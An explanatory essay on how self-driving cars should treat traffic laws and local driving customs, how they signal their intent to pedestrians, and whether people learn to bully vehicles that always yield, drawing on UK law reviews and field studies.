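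### Three questions in Britain

In 2018, before any robotaxis were operating in Britain, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission began reviewing the law on automated vehicles. These public bodies, which recommend changes to the law, asked whether an automated vehicle should ever mount the pavement, exceed the speed limit or edge through pedestrians. *How should automated vehicles (AVs) interpret the rules of the road?* (Ricci, Shergold and Parkhurst, 2021) describes the responses as "very mixed".

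The Commissions asked about three reasons for driving on the pavement: avoiding a collision, letting an emergency vehicle pass and keeping traffic moving. Avoiding a collision is the easiest to defend, provided the pavement is empty. The Highway Code already allows driving on a pavement in an emergency, although it advises drivers making way for an ambulance to avoid mounting the kerb. Keeping traffic moving is a much weaker reason because it puts pedestrians at risk to save drivers time.

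The question about speed concerned the margin that police usually tolerate. Guidance for police in England generally sets this at 10% of the limit plus 2 mph, so a driver in a 30 mph zone can often do almost 35 without a penalty. A car that keeps strictly to 30 may frustrate the drivers behind it and tempt them to overtake. But if two cars brake equally hard from the same point, one from 30 mph and the other from 35, the faster car is still travelling at √(35² − 30²), or about 18 mph, where the slower one stops. The margin exists partly because speedometers are imprecise and people's attention lapses. Software can hold a steady speed, so it needs the margin less.

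The Commissions' third question was whether a vehicle could ever edge through pedestrians in a way that might injure someone who didn't move. A car surrounded by a crowd leaving a stadium may have no other way to get out. Human drivers creep forward in this situation, and most people step aside. Creeping can be a polite request if the car will stop for anyone who stays put, but the Commissions' wording describes a threat, which is harder to justify. People who can't move quickly or haven't noticed the car would be most at risk.

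The Commissions' final report, in January 2022, focused on who should be held responsible for a violation. It recommended that when a vehicle driving itself breaks a traffic rule, a regulator should take action against the company behind it, and the courts should not prosecute the person in the driver's seat. This would give the company a reason to care about violations, but the recommendation doesn't settle which violations, if any, the company may plan for its vehicles to commit.

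### "Careful and competent"

Under the Automated Vehicles Act 2024, the government may authorise a vehicle as self-driving only if it can travel "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as having "an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction", so it does not require perfect obedience. However, the word "risk" describes a possible mistake better than a planned violation. Software with a rolling-stop feature would commit an infraction every time the conditions were met, and a company would struggle to describe that as a low risk.

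The Act also requires ministers to publish a statement of safety principles, which must aim for vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and for safer roads overall. This standard resembles the existing test for careless driving, which compares a driver with what people expect of a competent and careful one. In Bicchieri's terms, the standard is closer to a normative expectation than an empirical one, so driving on past a waiting pedestrian isn't careful or competent just because most turning drivers in London do it.

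Driving carefully and competently could matter more than obeying the law. Ricci and colleagues explain that breaking a "must" rule in the Highway Code is an offence, whereas a "should" rule is advice that courts can take into account when judging someone's driving. Giving way to a pedestrian at a side road is a "should" rule. A vehicle built only to avoid offences could ignore it, and so fail to drive as a careful and competent person would.

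The Department for Transport asked for evidence on the principles in the summer of 2025, and it aims to have the Act fully in force in the second half of 2027. A statement that only sets a target for crashes would leave companies free to choose between equally safe customs. To protect pedestrians from being hurried or ignored, the statement would also have to cover how vehicles behave around them when there is no crash.

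### What people in Bristol wanted

Ricci and colleagues ran eight focus groups with 65 people in the Bristol area in 2018, using pictures from the Highway Code to prompt discussion. Participants generally expected and hoped that automated vehicles would follow the Code. Cyclists were especially keen. One who was shown the recommended distance for overtaking a bicycle said, "I wish I did get overtaken like that." Others looked forward to vehicles that kept to 20 mph limits without the impatience they saw in human drivers.

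The same groups also described road users breaking rules by agreement. In two of them, people imagined students near a crossing, on their phones. A driver who ought to stop might exchange a look with them and drive on. One group wondered how an automated vehicle would manage this "consensual breaking of the rules". Participants also saw pulling out into heavy traffic as "a calculated risk", and one joked that a vehicle biased towards safety might wait at the junction for two days.

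These views can be reconciled. The cyclists wanted strict compliance with a rule that protects them from drivers. In the imagined case, the students give up their own protection and put nobody else at risk. A rolling stop endangers someone the driver hasn't seen and who hasn't consented to the risk.

Sixty-five people are too few to represent the British public, and these participants were better educated than average and mostly middle-aged and white. They met shortly after two fatal crashes in the United States, one involving a Tesla and the other an Uber test vehicle, which may have made them more cautious. They were also imagining vehicles that few of them could have encountered.

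Ricci and colleagues complain that both developers and the Law Commissions concentrated on exceptions to the rules, when the everyday rules are unclear. For instance, if drivers should give way to someone "waiting to cross", it is unclear whether that includes a pedestrian who is still walking towards the kerb. A vehicle has to decide this many times a day, but may go months without needing an exception such as mounting a pavement.

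### Always obey the written law

The simplest policy is for automated vehicles to obey every traffic law. The best argument for it is that elected bodies should decide the rules of the road, because they make laws in public and people who dislike a law can campaign against it. A company that programs its cars to ignore a law changes the rule for everyone who meets those cars, without asking them. A software update can also spread a habit like rolling past stop signs to tens of thousands of cars overnight, whereas a single driver who does it affects one neighbourhood. Strict obedience would also put useful pressure on bad laws, because a fleet of cars driving slowly on a road with an absurdly low limit would soon make people demand a better one.

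This policy rules out only customs that require breaking the law, such as the Pittsburgh left. The law often gives someone priority without requiring them to use it, so a Norwegian driver breaks no rule by letting a cyclist ride across first. The first-on rule at Sugden's bridge is also legal.

Vague laws and conflicting laws pose a harder problem. British drivers must not drive "without reasonable consideration for other road users", and nobody can program that rule without deciding what is reasonable. Waymo's car behind the delivery truck had to break one rule or the other, so a policy of always obeying the law gives no guidance in that case.

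### Drive as careful locals do

Another policy is to copy careful local drivers, including their minor violations. Other people plan around what they expect a car to do, and a car that surprises them can cause a crash even when it is obeying the law. Where everyone drives 35 in a 30 zone, other cars will close in on a car doing 30 and pull out to pass it. Careful drivers have also learned things that aren't in the law, such as which junctions have poor sightlines.

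But someone has to decide which drivers count as careful. If a developer picks those with few crashes, the group will include many who speed and roll through stop signs, because most violations end harmlessly. If the developer picks those who obey the law, the policy becomes much the same as strict obedience. Local habits can also favor drivers over people who have no say in them. When most drivers fail to give way at side roads, pedestrians learn to wait, and a newcomer watching the traffic could conclude that everyone is content with the arrangement.

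The argument from surprise is sound, but it supports less than its defenders want. It justifies predicting that other drivers will speed, leaving them room to pass, and stopping gently when a driver close behind may not expect a stop, all of which an automated vehicle can do without breaking the law.

### Depart from the law only for a strong reason

The third policy allows a violation only where rules conflict or safety requires one. It covers the case of the delivery truck and the collision that a car can avoid by mounting an empty pavement. California's exception for violations that make people safer is a version of this policy. The difficulty is keeping the list of accepted reasons short.

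Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025), in *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, gave 18 experts a harder case. An automated vehicle is taking a passenger to an important meeting on a road with a solid double yellow line when it comes up behind a cyclist travelling at half its speed. The opposite lane is empty, but there is no safe passing zone in sight. The passenger will arrive on time if the vehicle keeps its speed, but staying behind the cyclist would make a 4-minute stretch take 8 minutes.

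The experts consistently put safety first but were flexible about the law, depending on the circumstances. Based on their answers, Suryana and colleagues propose that a vehicle may break a rule, within limits, when following it strictly would undermine important values. This goes further than the narrow exception for safety. Here, the vehicle can obey the rule and stay behind the cyclist without endangering them. The main drawback of obeying is delay, so the question is whether delay can ever justify breaking the rule.

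If it can, the rolling stop becomes harder to exclude, since it also saves time when the road seems clear. It's reasonable to object that 4 minutes is much longer than 2 seconds, or that the drivers stuck behind may attempt something worse than a careful overtake. But the double line usually marks a place where drivers can't see far enough ahead to pass safely, and an opposite lane that is empty now may not be empty in 5 seconds. A passenger's hurry wouldn't be enough to justify crossing, and the vehicle would need evidence that the line's purpose didn't apply, such as a clear view well beyond the cyclist.

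The table applies the three policies to four cases, taking the third policy in its narrow form.

| Case | Always obey | Copy careful locals | Depart only for conflict or safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty all-way stop | Stop | Roll, if careful locals do | Stop |
| 30 mph limit, traffic at 35 | Stay at 30 | Do about 35 | Stay at 30 unless that is dangerous |
| Slow cyclist, double yellow line | Wait | Pass when clear | Wait |
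| Mounting an empty pavement to avoid a crash | Only if the law has an exception | Mount it | Mount it |

The experts' approval of flexibility is only modest evidence for it. Suryana and colleagues recruited the experts through professional networks and then referrals, and 12 of the 18 were academics. They included specialists in ethics, law and safety, but the study didn't set out to represent cyclists, who would have to trust the vehicle's judgement as it passed them. The cyclists in Bristol might have approved of less flexibility than the experts did.

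On balance, the third policy is the best of the three, if companies must state their exceptions in advance and regulators can reject them. Tesla's seven conditions for the rolling stop were a good model for writing down an exception, since anyone could read and criticise them. Tesla's mistake was to put the feature on public roads over a year before discussing it with the regulator.

### California's notices and the UN rules

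California police couldn't ticket the Waymo in San Bruno, but since July 2026 they have been able to issue a notice of noncompliance to the company behind a driverless car. Although the notice is not a fine, the company has to pass it on to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles, which can restrict or suspend permits for driverless cars.

The notices bring back some of the discretion that police use with human drivers, though they don't settle which violations are acceptable. An officer can overlook a car that carefully passes a delivery truck and report one that disobeys a sign. Several notices about the same manoeuvre would also show the department that the cause was a policy or a fault in the software, which no single ticket could. However, the system depends on an officer seeing the violation, and penalties remain unsettled elsewhere. Axios' *Future of Mobility* points out that human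 drivers who obstruct emergency crews can face fines or jail, while it is unclear how NHTSA would punish a robotaxi company for doing the same.

International regulators have concentrated on safety. Suryana and colleagues describe United Nations guidelines from 2023 that compare an automated vehicle with a model of a "competent and careful" driver, for example when another car cuts in or the car ahead brakes. Everyone benefits from avoiding a crash in these situations, so the comparison can't show whether a vehicle should cross a yellow line to save its passenger time. The first global rules for robotaxis followed in June 2026. *The Wild West era of robotaxis is starting to end* (Vargas, 2026) reports that they set common safety expectations, but that local rules and city approvals remain major obstacles. A company that meets the common standard will therefore still have to work out, country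 by country, what its cars should do when drivers routinely break the law.

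## How a vehicle without a driver shows what it will do

Pedestrians need to recognise when a car is giving way to them. With a human driver, they can look at the driver's face or watch for a wave, though drivers rarely gesture. A robotaxi can signal only through its movement and any external display its designers add (lights, text or sounds for people outside the vehicle).

### A driver dressed as a car seat

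Researchers at Stanford University wanted to see how pedestrians react to an empty driver's seat, but California still required a person to sit there. In *Ghost Driver*, Rothenbücher, Li and colleagues (2016) hid the driver in a costume that looked like a car seat. See-through black fabric covered the driver's face, and the driver steered with the bottom of the wheel. They also added sensors as props and stickers that read "Stanford Autonomous Car".

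They filmed 67 people meeting the car on campus, 49 at a crosswalk near a car park exit and 18 at a traffic circle, where they concentrated on cyclists. A coordinator told the driver by radio when to set off, so the car would reach the crosswalk just as someone was about to cross. The car drove conservatively on the first day. On the second, it approached faster, stopped later, and then briefly started moving again as the pedestrian was about to cross.

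Of the 30 people the team interviewed, 24 had noticed that the car had no driver and 26 thought it was driving itself. Almost everyone crossed in front of it anyway. Only two of the 67 people clearly avoided doing so, both on the second day, and they looked for a driver who could clear up the confusion. Some others slowed or paused when the car started again.

Rothenbücher and colleagues infer that most pedestrians may not need a robotic face or special lights. But the crosswalk was an easy test. Pedestrians have the right of way there and cars leaving the car park have to stop, so people only had to work out whether the car was stopping. The study had no comparison with a visible driver, so it can't show how much the empty seat changed pedestrians' behavior.

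### What the empty seat changed

A later study in the Netherlands, *On-Road and Online Studies to Investigate Beliefs and Behaviors* (2020), observed 130 people and compared the disguised car with a normal one. Groups looked at the normal car for less time than people on their own did, perhaps because each person relied on the others to watch the traffic. With the disguised car, groups looked for longer. They may have been unsure what it would do, or may also have been pointing it out to each other, which people will probably stop doing as driverless cars become common.

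In *¡Vamos!*, Currano, Park and colleagues (2018) also used the method in Mexico, where they observed pedestrians meeting the car. According to The Drive's *How Cornell Disguised Drivers to Gauge the Public’s Reaction to Autonomous Vehicles*, some people in Mexico City were playful, walking directly in front of the car or nudging their friends towards it. People in Colima, a more rural place, were more sceptical and more likely to let it go first. The Drive gives no counts and doesn't compare these reactions with how the same people treat ordinary cars, so pedestrians in Colima may be more cautious around all traffic.

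The empty driver's seat may also change whom people blame. One pedestrian at Stanford, upset that the car had crept forward, told the interviewer, "if it were a person I'd have a really negative reaction". If people excuse a machine for behavior they would resent in a driver, its developer will hear fewer complaints when it breaks a norm. That tolerance may not last, since the people in Chandler who complained about Waymo's vans were unforgiving.

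### How a pedestrian can tell that a car is stopping

At a steady speed, a car's time to arrival (its distance divided by its speed) falls by one second every second. If the car brakes, the time falls more slowly, at a rate of

1 − *ad* / *v*²

seconds per second, where *d* is the distance, *v* is the speed and *a* is how hard the car is braking. A car that will stop exactly at the pedestrian has to brake at *v*² / (2*d*), which makes the rate one half. So if the time to arrival is falling by less than half a second per second, the car will stop before it reaches the pedestrian, provided it keeps braking as hard.

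The table shows a car that starts 40 metres away at 10 metres per second, 4 seconds from the pedestrian.

| Braking | Time to arrival one second later | Where the car stops |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.0 s | It doesn't |
| 1.5 m/s² | 3.6 s | 6.7 m before the pedestrian |
| 2.5 m/s² | 4.2 s | 20 m before the pedestrian |

After one second, the harder braking has made twice as much difference as the gentler braking, so a pedestrian at the kerb should notice it more easily.

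*Pedestrian crossing decisions can be explained by bounded optimal decision-making* (2024) reports an experiment in which more people crossed early when the car braked harder. When the car began 2.3 seconds away, braking had a statistically significant effect on when people set off (p = 0.005). If braking made no difference, an effect at least this large would arise by chance in only about 1 in 200 experiments.

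People also set off earlier when the yielding car had been slow to begin with (p < 0.00015), which suggests that they take low speed itself as a sign of yielding. This is often sensible, but an automated vehicle that creeps along because of uncertainty in its software may seem to be yielding.

People made a different mistake when the car kept a steady speed. They were more willing to cross in front of a faster car than a slower one that would arrive at the same time. A car 4 seconds away is 33 metres away at 30 km/h and 67 metres at 60 km/h. The extra distance seems to reassure people, though the faster car would do far more harm. An automated vehicle on a fast road therefore has to be ready for people to step into gaps that are too short.

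*A Human-Like Pedestrian Model for Automated Driving Simulations* (2026) reports that when cars approached at the same high speed, pedestrians began crossing sooner if the car started braking earlier and stopped farther from the crosswalk. Its simulated pedestrian appears to reproduce this effect, so developers could use it to compare ways of braking before trying them on a street.

If the car in the table waited one second before braking, it would need to brake at about 2.1 m/s² instead of 1.5 to stop in the same place. The pedestrian would get a stronger signal but have less time to act on it, and would see no sign of stopping during that first second. A car signals most clearly by braking early and firmly enough to stop well short.

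Firm braking is less comfortable for passengers, and a car that stops 20 metres away leaves a gap that another driver could take as an invitation to enter. The car could instead slow early and gently. *A Review of Virtual Reality Studies on Autonomous Vehicle–Pedestrian Interaction* (2024) reports that this might let a vehicle speed up again without stopping. But gentle braking could be too subtle, which may be why some pedestrians in Washington hesitated.

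A car's position in the road can also help show that it will yield. If the car moves away from the kerb as it slows, it leaves more room for someone to step out. But drivers also move away from the kerb when they mean to steer around a pedestrian without stopping, so the movement is a poor signal unless the car also brakes.

Even when a car is obviously braking, a pedestrian has to work out whether it is braking for them or for other traffic, which was more common in Leeds. *Hello, is it me you're stopping for* (Lee, 2024) tested whether people can tell the difference, using 30 participants in virtual-reality headsets. They crossed more often when the approaching car was yielding to them, so they could tell at least partly from the way it slowed.

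### A strip of light in Gothenburg

In *Communicating Intent of Automated Vehicles to Pedestrians*, Habibovic, Malmsten Lundgren and colleagues (2018) tested an external display in Sweden. They mounted a one-metre strip of lights at the top of a Volvo's windscreen and used it to display four messages.

| Message | Lights |
|---|---|
| The car is driving itself | Only the middle of the strip is lit |
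| It is about to yield | The light spreads to both ends |
| It is waiting | The whole strip pulses slowly |
| It is about to drive off | The light shrinks back to the middle |

The car was a right-hand-drive model with a dummy steering wheel on the left, where pedestrians in Sweden expect the driver. To make the car appear to drive itself, the person behind the dummy wheel read a newspaper while someone in the right-hand seat drove.

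In the first experiment, nine people stood at the edge of a dead-end street and imagined they were at a zebra crossing. Eight noticed the lights, but none worked out their purpose. After an explanation and a demonstration, all nine understood the messages about yielding, waiting and driving off, and seven understood the message that the car was driving itself. Three people said they would start to cross before the car had stopped when it used the lights, compared with one when it didn't.

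The second experiment took place in a parking garage, where it is less clear who should yield. The researchers dropped the pulsing signal, which several people had found confusing. Twenty-four people crossed to a parking meter and back, and rated how safe they felt from 1 (unsafe) to 5 (safe). The table gives the median ratings.

| What the car was doing | Ordinary car | Automated, no lights | Automated, with lights |
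|---|---|---|---|
| Approaching, then stopping | 5 | 3 | 5 |
| Standing still | 5 | 4 | 5 |

In the ordinary car, the person behind the dummy wheel tried to make eye contact with pedestrians, while in the automated car that person read a newspaper. The lights therefore seem to have made up completely for a driver who looked inattentive, but the experiment didn't test whether they could make up for an absent one. A person ignoring the road may worry pedestrians more than an empty seat does, which could explain why these pedestrians were more uneasy than those at Stanford.

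The ratings also came from people who had already met the car nine times and heard an explanation of the lights. The ratings therefore show how a display might work once everyone knows it, not when a robotaxi first arrives. Feeling safer is an improvement only if the danger is small, and Habibovic and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether the lights would make pedestrians safer.

### A smiling car in Nottingham

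In *On face value*, Large, Harvey and colleagues (2025) tested displays on people who had no training and had not signed up for an experiment. They drove a Nissan Leaf around the University of Nottingham's campus with the driver hidden in a seat costume, while a colleague in the back posed as a passenger and controlled the display. They analysed the behaviour of 520 pedestrians at three zebra crossings and one unmarked crossing point.

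The most humanlike design showed a face on the front of the car. Its eyes looked from side to side, and when someone was waiting, it smiled beside a speech bubble with the words "I am giving way". Another design showed a picture of a car and the words "giving way". A third used only a strip of lights above the windscreen, where a single "eye" moved from side to side and blinked to show that the car was yielding. For comparison, the car also drove with no display.

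Most people apparently decided whether to cross without relying on the display. Of the 43 survey respondents who had been waiting to cross, 17 said they had noticed it before deciding and 10 said it had influenced them. When asked what information mattered most in their decision, people named the car's speed or distance in 43 of 62 answers, the display in 10, and the car's position in the road in 7.

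Fifteen of the 18 people who rated the blinking eye found it unclear, while about two-thirds of those who rated the face or the plain words found them clear. People looked at the car for an average of 2.9 seconds when it showed the face and 1.9 seconds when it had no display. They also took longer to cross when it showed the face, at 8.5 seconds compared with 7.6.

Large and colleagues attribute the slower crossing to curiosity rather than confusion, and the survey results support this. But a curious pedestrian still spends almost a second longer in the road, and may be looking at the car's smiling face instead of checking the next lane. The face also had the highest average likeability rating, but the differences between designs were not statistically significant, and popularity is a poor guide to which display is safest.

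The study was an easy test of the displays, because the car gave way to everyone who wanted to cross. The researcher in the back switched on the yielding message as the car began to brake, so the display always matched the car's movement. Pedestrians therefore lost nothing by either trusting the display or ignoring it.

On film, 47 of the 520 pedestrians appeared to thank the car with a gesture. Some may have thought it had a driver, since only 33 of the 64 people surveyed were sure it was driving itself and 20 were unsure. Others may have thanked it out of habit. An automated vehicle should not mistake a hand raised in thanks for a request to stop or an offer to let it go first.

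### How a display can mislead

A pedestrian who glances at the Swedish strip while it is half lit can't tell whether the light is spreading, which means the car is about to yield, or shrinking, which means it is about to drive off. They have to watch long enough to see which way the light is moving, and a wrong guess could put them in front of a car that is pulling away.

The problem gets worse when developers use different codes. In Gothenburg, a fully lit strip meant that the car was yielding, while in Nottingham one in the same place meant only that the car was driving itself. A visitor who had learned the Swedish code could step out in front of a British car that wasn't going to stop.

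The colour of a light can also be ambiguous. Habibovic and colleagues rejected green because people associate it with traffic lights. A green light on a car could mean that the pedestrian may go or that the car may go. They also ruled out red, blue and amber, which already have other uses on the road, and chose a yellowish white. Written words are clearer, but only to people who can see them and read the language.

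Some designs avoid ambiguity by giving pedestrians instructions. In 2015 Mercedes showed a concept car that projected a zebra crossing onto the road and gave a sound signal to cross. But a car can't guarantee that it is safe to cross, because another driver may be about to overtake it. Large and colleagues note that in such situations the Highway Code tells drivers not to wave pedestrians across or invite them with lights or the horn. Many researchers therefore prefer a display that shows only what the car will do.

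Several people may see the same message. Suppose a car shows "giving way" to a woman at the kerb, and a man waiting 20 metres further along sees it too. The car stops for the woman and then drives on, just as the man steps out. The Nottingham designs could direct a message to the left or the right, but that wouldn't help here because both people are on the same side. Braking is ambiguous too, though a car that stops just short of the woman gives the man a good clue that it has stopped for her. Human drivers have the same difficulty when they nod or wave at a crowd.

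*External Human Machine Interfaces Can Be Misleading* concludes that displays announcing what a car will do lead people to cross earlier, and may make them rely too much on the display and too little on the car's movement.

In IET's *Psychological model could make driverless cars more human friendly*, Gustav Markkula, who studies road users at the University of Leeds, says that pedestrians seem to add up evidence from a car's distance, speed, braking and headlight flashes. In "drift diffusion" models of how people decide, a person acts when the total reaches a threshold.

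Suppose, with invented numbers, that a pedestrian crosses once the evidence that a car is yielding reaches 10 points. If the car's braking adds 2 points a second, the pedestrian sets off after 5 seconds. If a display adds another 3 points a second, they set off after 2 seconds. Suppose instead that the display shows the yielding message by mistake, and the car's failure to slow subtracts 1 point a second. The display outweighs that warning, so the total still rises by 2 points a second and the pedestrian steps out after 5 seconds, if the car hasn't already passed.

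The review of virtual-reality studies cites a recommendation to show a message only when it is safe to cross, because people may misread a message that the car is not yielding. But pedestrians would then need to know that a blank display means "not yielding". They could also see no message because the display is broken or the car doesn't have one.

### Whether one display could work everywhere

Designers often want a display to replace eye contact, and one of the pedestrians in Gothenburg described the lights as "almost like having eye contact with the driver". But eye contact has no single meaning for a display to copy. *Cross-national differences in drivers’ eye contact and traffic violations* describes a survey in which countries differed less in how often drivers made eye contact at a roundabout than in why. Mexican drivers tended to avoid it to reduce tension, but also often reported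 using it to assert their right of way.

The survey was about drivers looking at other drivers, so it may not apply to pedestrians, but it gives designers a reason to be careful with cars that have eyes. A designer might make the eyes turn towards someone to show that the car has detected them, but that person might take the look as a claim to go first. The face in Nottingham came with words that removed this doubt, but a test on a British campus can't show how people in Mexico City would interpret it.

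### When a display is worth adding

The best argument for displays is that pedestrians can see an approaching car slow down but can't tell whether a stopped car will stay put. Much of the confusion at Stanford came from this uncertainty, when the car stopped and then started again.

*Autonomous Vehicle Visual Signals for Pedestrians* (2020) supports using displays when a stationary car is about to move. In a test with 14 people, lights signalling that the car was about to accelerate led people to stop crossing much earlier. In a separate test with 19 people, lights made no significant difference to crossing in front of an approaching car, whether or not it was stopping (p = 0.933). The samples are small, but the pattern makes sense, because the lights changed people's behaviour when they couldn't judge from the car's movement what it would do.

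The evidence on approaching cars is more mixed. Habibovic and colleagues found that the lights made the biggest difference to how safe people felt when the car was approaching, and the virtual-reality review describes several studies in which a yielding message led people to decide sooner or start crossing sooner. Displays may therefore help people who have learned to trust them. But only seven of the review's studies (23%) varied how the vehicle drove. If the braking is always the same, an experiment can show that adding a display helps, but not whether clearer braking would have helped just as much.

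People do want displays. When Large and colleagues asked what a future automated vehicle should communicate, 25 of 35 answers named a gesture, light, sound, text message or eye contact. Some of this preference may be habit, since most respondents had just crossed without using the display. But reassurance has some value even if it doesn't change their decision, particularly for people who would otherwise avoid crossing.

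Sound could help pedestrians who are blind or otherwise can't see a car's visual signals, such as lights or a smiling face. A quiet electric car gives them little warning. Habibovic and colleagues report that Google added sounds to its electric test cars that mimicked those of ordinary cars. People can hear from such a sound that a car is there, and changes in it could also indicate whether the car is slowing. A spoken "giving way" would be more specific, but everyone nearby would hear it, including people for whom the car isn't stopping.

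On balance, developers should rely on early, visible braking and use displays mainly to show when a stopped car is about to move. The car must still check that nobody is in front of it, because some people won't see or understand the display. The software should also link any yielding message to the brakes, so the message can't appear while the car is keeping its speed.

If companies use displays, they should agree on what each signal means. Large and colleagues chose blue-green lights because a draft from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) recommended that colour. A common colour would help people recognise an automated vehicle, but they still wouldn't know whether a fully lit strip means that the car is yielding or only that it is driving itself. Before approving a signal, regulators could test it in each country where companies want to use it, by showing it for one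 second to people who have never seen it and asking them what the car is about to do.

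## What happens when people learn that the vehicle will yield

The more clearly a car shows that it will stop, the sooner people may learn that they never have to wait for it. In *Pedestrians, Autonomous Vehicles, and Cities*, Millard-Ball (2018) predicts that pedestrians will be able to go first with impunity because automated vehicles avoid risk. The custom of waiting for cars would then fade. Scientific American concludes that "local customs will be irrelevant", since people at every corner will face cars that yield.

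In the crossing game, a pedestrian who is sure that the car will wait gets 1 by going and −1 by waiting, so they go. A car that never risks a collision can't make them wait, because going first would mean risking one.

Millard-Ball (2016) argues in *Playing Chicken with Autonomous Vehicles* that pedestrians on most streets yield to cars even when they have the right of way, because a human driver might be drunk or distracted. Pedestrians therefore yield partly out of fear, and if that fear faded at marked crossings, they would behave more as the law intends.

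The argument holds only if pedestrians can tell which cars are automated, a condition that The Drive's *Pedestrians could bully self driving cars into traffic jam hell* takes from Millard-Ball's paper. The car also needs room to stop. If it responds in half a second and brakes at 6 m/s², it needs about 10 metres at 30 km/h and 23 metres at 50 km/h. Even a car programmed to yield can't stop in time for someone who steps out closer than that.

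Millard-Ball imagines a 2050 in which pedestrians cross Manhattan wherever they like, traffic is gridlocked and children play basketball on residential streets. Automated cars might also cut in front of one another, since the car behind is certain to brake. Millard-Ball told UC Santa Cruz's *driving change* that he hadn't tried stepping in front of an automated car himself because they always came into view "a bit too late".

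### A very slow game of chicken

*Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle* (Soni and Fox, April 2026) reports an experiment with a real vehicle that did not always yield. The vehicle, OpenPodcar2, is small and automated and carries one passenger. Whenever it and a pedestrian were on course to meet, it chose between full speed and half speed every half-second, using probabilities from the "sequential chicken" model. For safety, full speed was only 0.2 metres per second. To slow the 27 participants to match, the researchers made them place one foot on each floor tile. Each person crossed 20 times.

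Pedestrians won 57% of 572 contested encounters, which were recorded moments when the pedestrian and vehicle were on course to meet, rather than separate crossings. To keep the contests evenly matched, the experimenter moved the vehicle's starting point closer after the pedestrian won and further away after the pedestrian lost. The 57% therefore depends partly on this procedure and can't be used to predict who would win on a street.

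In the model, a player loses time by slowing down, and both players lose a fixed number of seconds if they crash. As the two approach the meeting point, each becomes more likely to slow, and as soon as one slows and the other doesn't, the other goes first. Soni and Fox adjusted the crash penalty until the model's players yielded at about the same distances as the people did. Almost no one had yielded by the time they were 4 metres from the meeting point, but nearly everyone yielded before reaching it if the vehicle hadn't.

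The model fit best when a crash counted as a loss of just 3 seconds. Someone who weighed a crash that lightly would accept a one-in-three chance of one to save a single second. Soni and Fox would expect a figure in the millions of seconds in real traffic. The 3-second figure makes more sense as a measure of how much people wanted to avoid an awkward moment, because the vehicle was too slow to do much harm and the model counts coming uncomfortably close as a crash.

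The human safety operator also complicates the result. The operator sat in the vehicle holding down a switch that cut the power when released. Participants knew that the operator would step in if they were in danger, although the crossing would then count as failed. After each of the three emergency stops, the pedestrian said they had been deliberately testing the operator and would have been less aggressive without one. These pedestrians did what Millard-Ball predicts, but they were relying on a person rather than the vehicle's software to stop it.

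Three stops in 540 crossings is also very few. Because every participant met a vehicle that sometimes kept going, we can't tell whether they would have been more assertive with one that always yielded.

### Shuttles in Norway

Bjørnskau and colleagues looked for the predicted change on real streets in Kongsberg and Oslo, where small automated buses ran with a steward on board and a top speed of 16 to 18 km/h. They interviewed pedestrians and cyclists along the routes at several points in 2019, expecting people to be wary at first and then to take advantage of the buses after two or three months. They thought people might eventually become considerate, out of a norm against bullying the weak.

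In Kongsberg, most people said they yielded to the shuttle. Pedestrians didn't report yielding less as the months passed, and away from zebra crossings they reported yielding more in September than in June. Most cyclists said they gave way even when riding over a zebra crossing, where Norwegian drivers usually let them go first.

Cyclists in Oslo did report yielding less to the shuttle in September than in June. The share who said they never yielded to it rose from 3% to 30%, and the average answer on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always) fell from 6.7 to 4.3, a statistically significant drop (p = 0.014). But only 32 cyclists answered in June, so the 3% is one person, and most of the 94 who answered in September must have been new to the survey.

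Bjørnskau and colleagues conclude that their results give the game theory only limited support, and offer several reasons. Between 15% and 25% of respondents weren't sure that the shuttle would stop, and this doubt didn't shrink over time. The doubt was justified, since video from Oslo showed that the shuttle often failed to yield when the rules required it. Commuters in Oslo also had more chance to learn how the shuttle behaved, because it ran during rush hour there, while in Kongsberg it initially ran only from 10 a.m. to 2 p.m. Pedestrians in a small town may worry about being recognised, which is less of a concern for a cyclist passing through Oslo. Finally, stepping aside in a pedestrian street takes so little effort that people may not care who goes first.

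The surveys also found that clear majorities in both cities agreed that people should give way to the shuttle and not force it to stop. That is evidence of a developing norm, although Bicchieri's definition also requires people to believe that others think the same. Some respondents may have agreed out of politeness. Kongsberg hopes to be a technology hub, and some people there told an interviewer that it wasn't okay to be negative about such trials.

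### Caution and mischief in the United States

For *It's just another car driving* (2025), Nordhoff, Hagenzieker and colleagues interviewed 52 Americans who regularly encounter driverless cars. Nineteen mentioned being more careful around the cars, 17 letting them pass, and 10 people taking advantage of them. One pedestrian stopped at night to let a driverless car go by, for fear of being hit. Another said it had become "really fun" to wait until the last second and then step off the kerb to make the cars stop. A cyclist rode more and more slowly in front of Cruise's cars to see what would happen, until the car behind came to a complete stop.

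These numbers are counts of people who raised each subject, and one person could raise several. They don't measure how often people wait for a robotaxi or cut one off.

A more recent analysis seems to support caution. In *Modeling Vehicle-Type-Specific Pedestrian Crash Avoidance Behavior in Safety-Critical Interactions*, Pu, Xie and colleagues (2026) report that simulated pedestrians yielded in 46% of avoidance events with automated vehicles, compared with 37% with human-driven ones. They trained one simulated pedestrian on 411 near-conflicts between pedestrians and self-driving test cars with visible sensors, and another on 2,404 near-conflicts between pedestrians and other vehicles, all recorded in six American cities. They then generated nearly 30,000 risky encounters for each type of vehicle.

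The gap may reflect differences in how the vehicles drove as well as the pedestrians' caution, because an event counted as the pedestrian yielding only if the vehicle braked little. The simulated pedestrians could also behave oddly. The one trained on ordinary vehicles averaged 2.17 metres per second, a jogging pace, when it faced the test car's movements.

The real recordings provide some evidence in the same direction. People moved at an average of 1.08 metres per second in near-conflicts with the test car and 1.28 in those with other vehicles. They may have been warier of the test car, or they may have met it in different situations.

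Many stories also describe drivers cutting off robotaxis. InsideEVs' *Austin Woman Says She Regularly Cuts Off Waymos* describes a video in which Riley Rojas says she goes ahead of Waymo's cars at stop signs even when it isn't her turn, because she knows they will stop. In *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), passengers complained about overly cautious driving, which left the cars open to being cut off, and one remarked that drivers in Wuhan, China, won't necessarily yield. These anecdotes show that some drivers have learned to exploit the cars, but not how many have or whether the same drivers are any more considerate towards people.

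### Jaywalking for points

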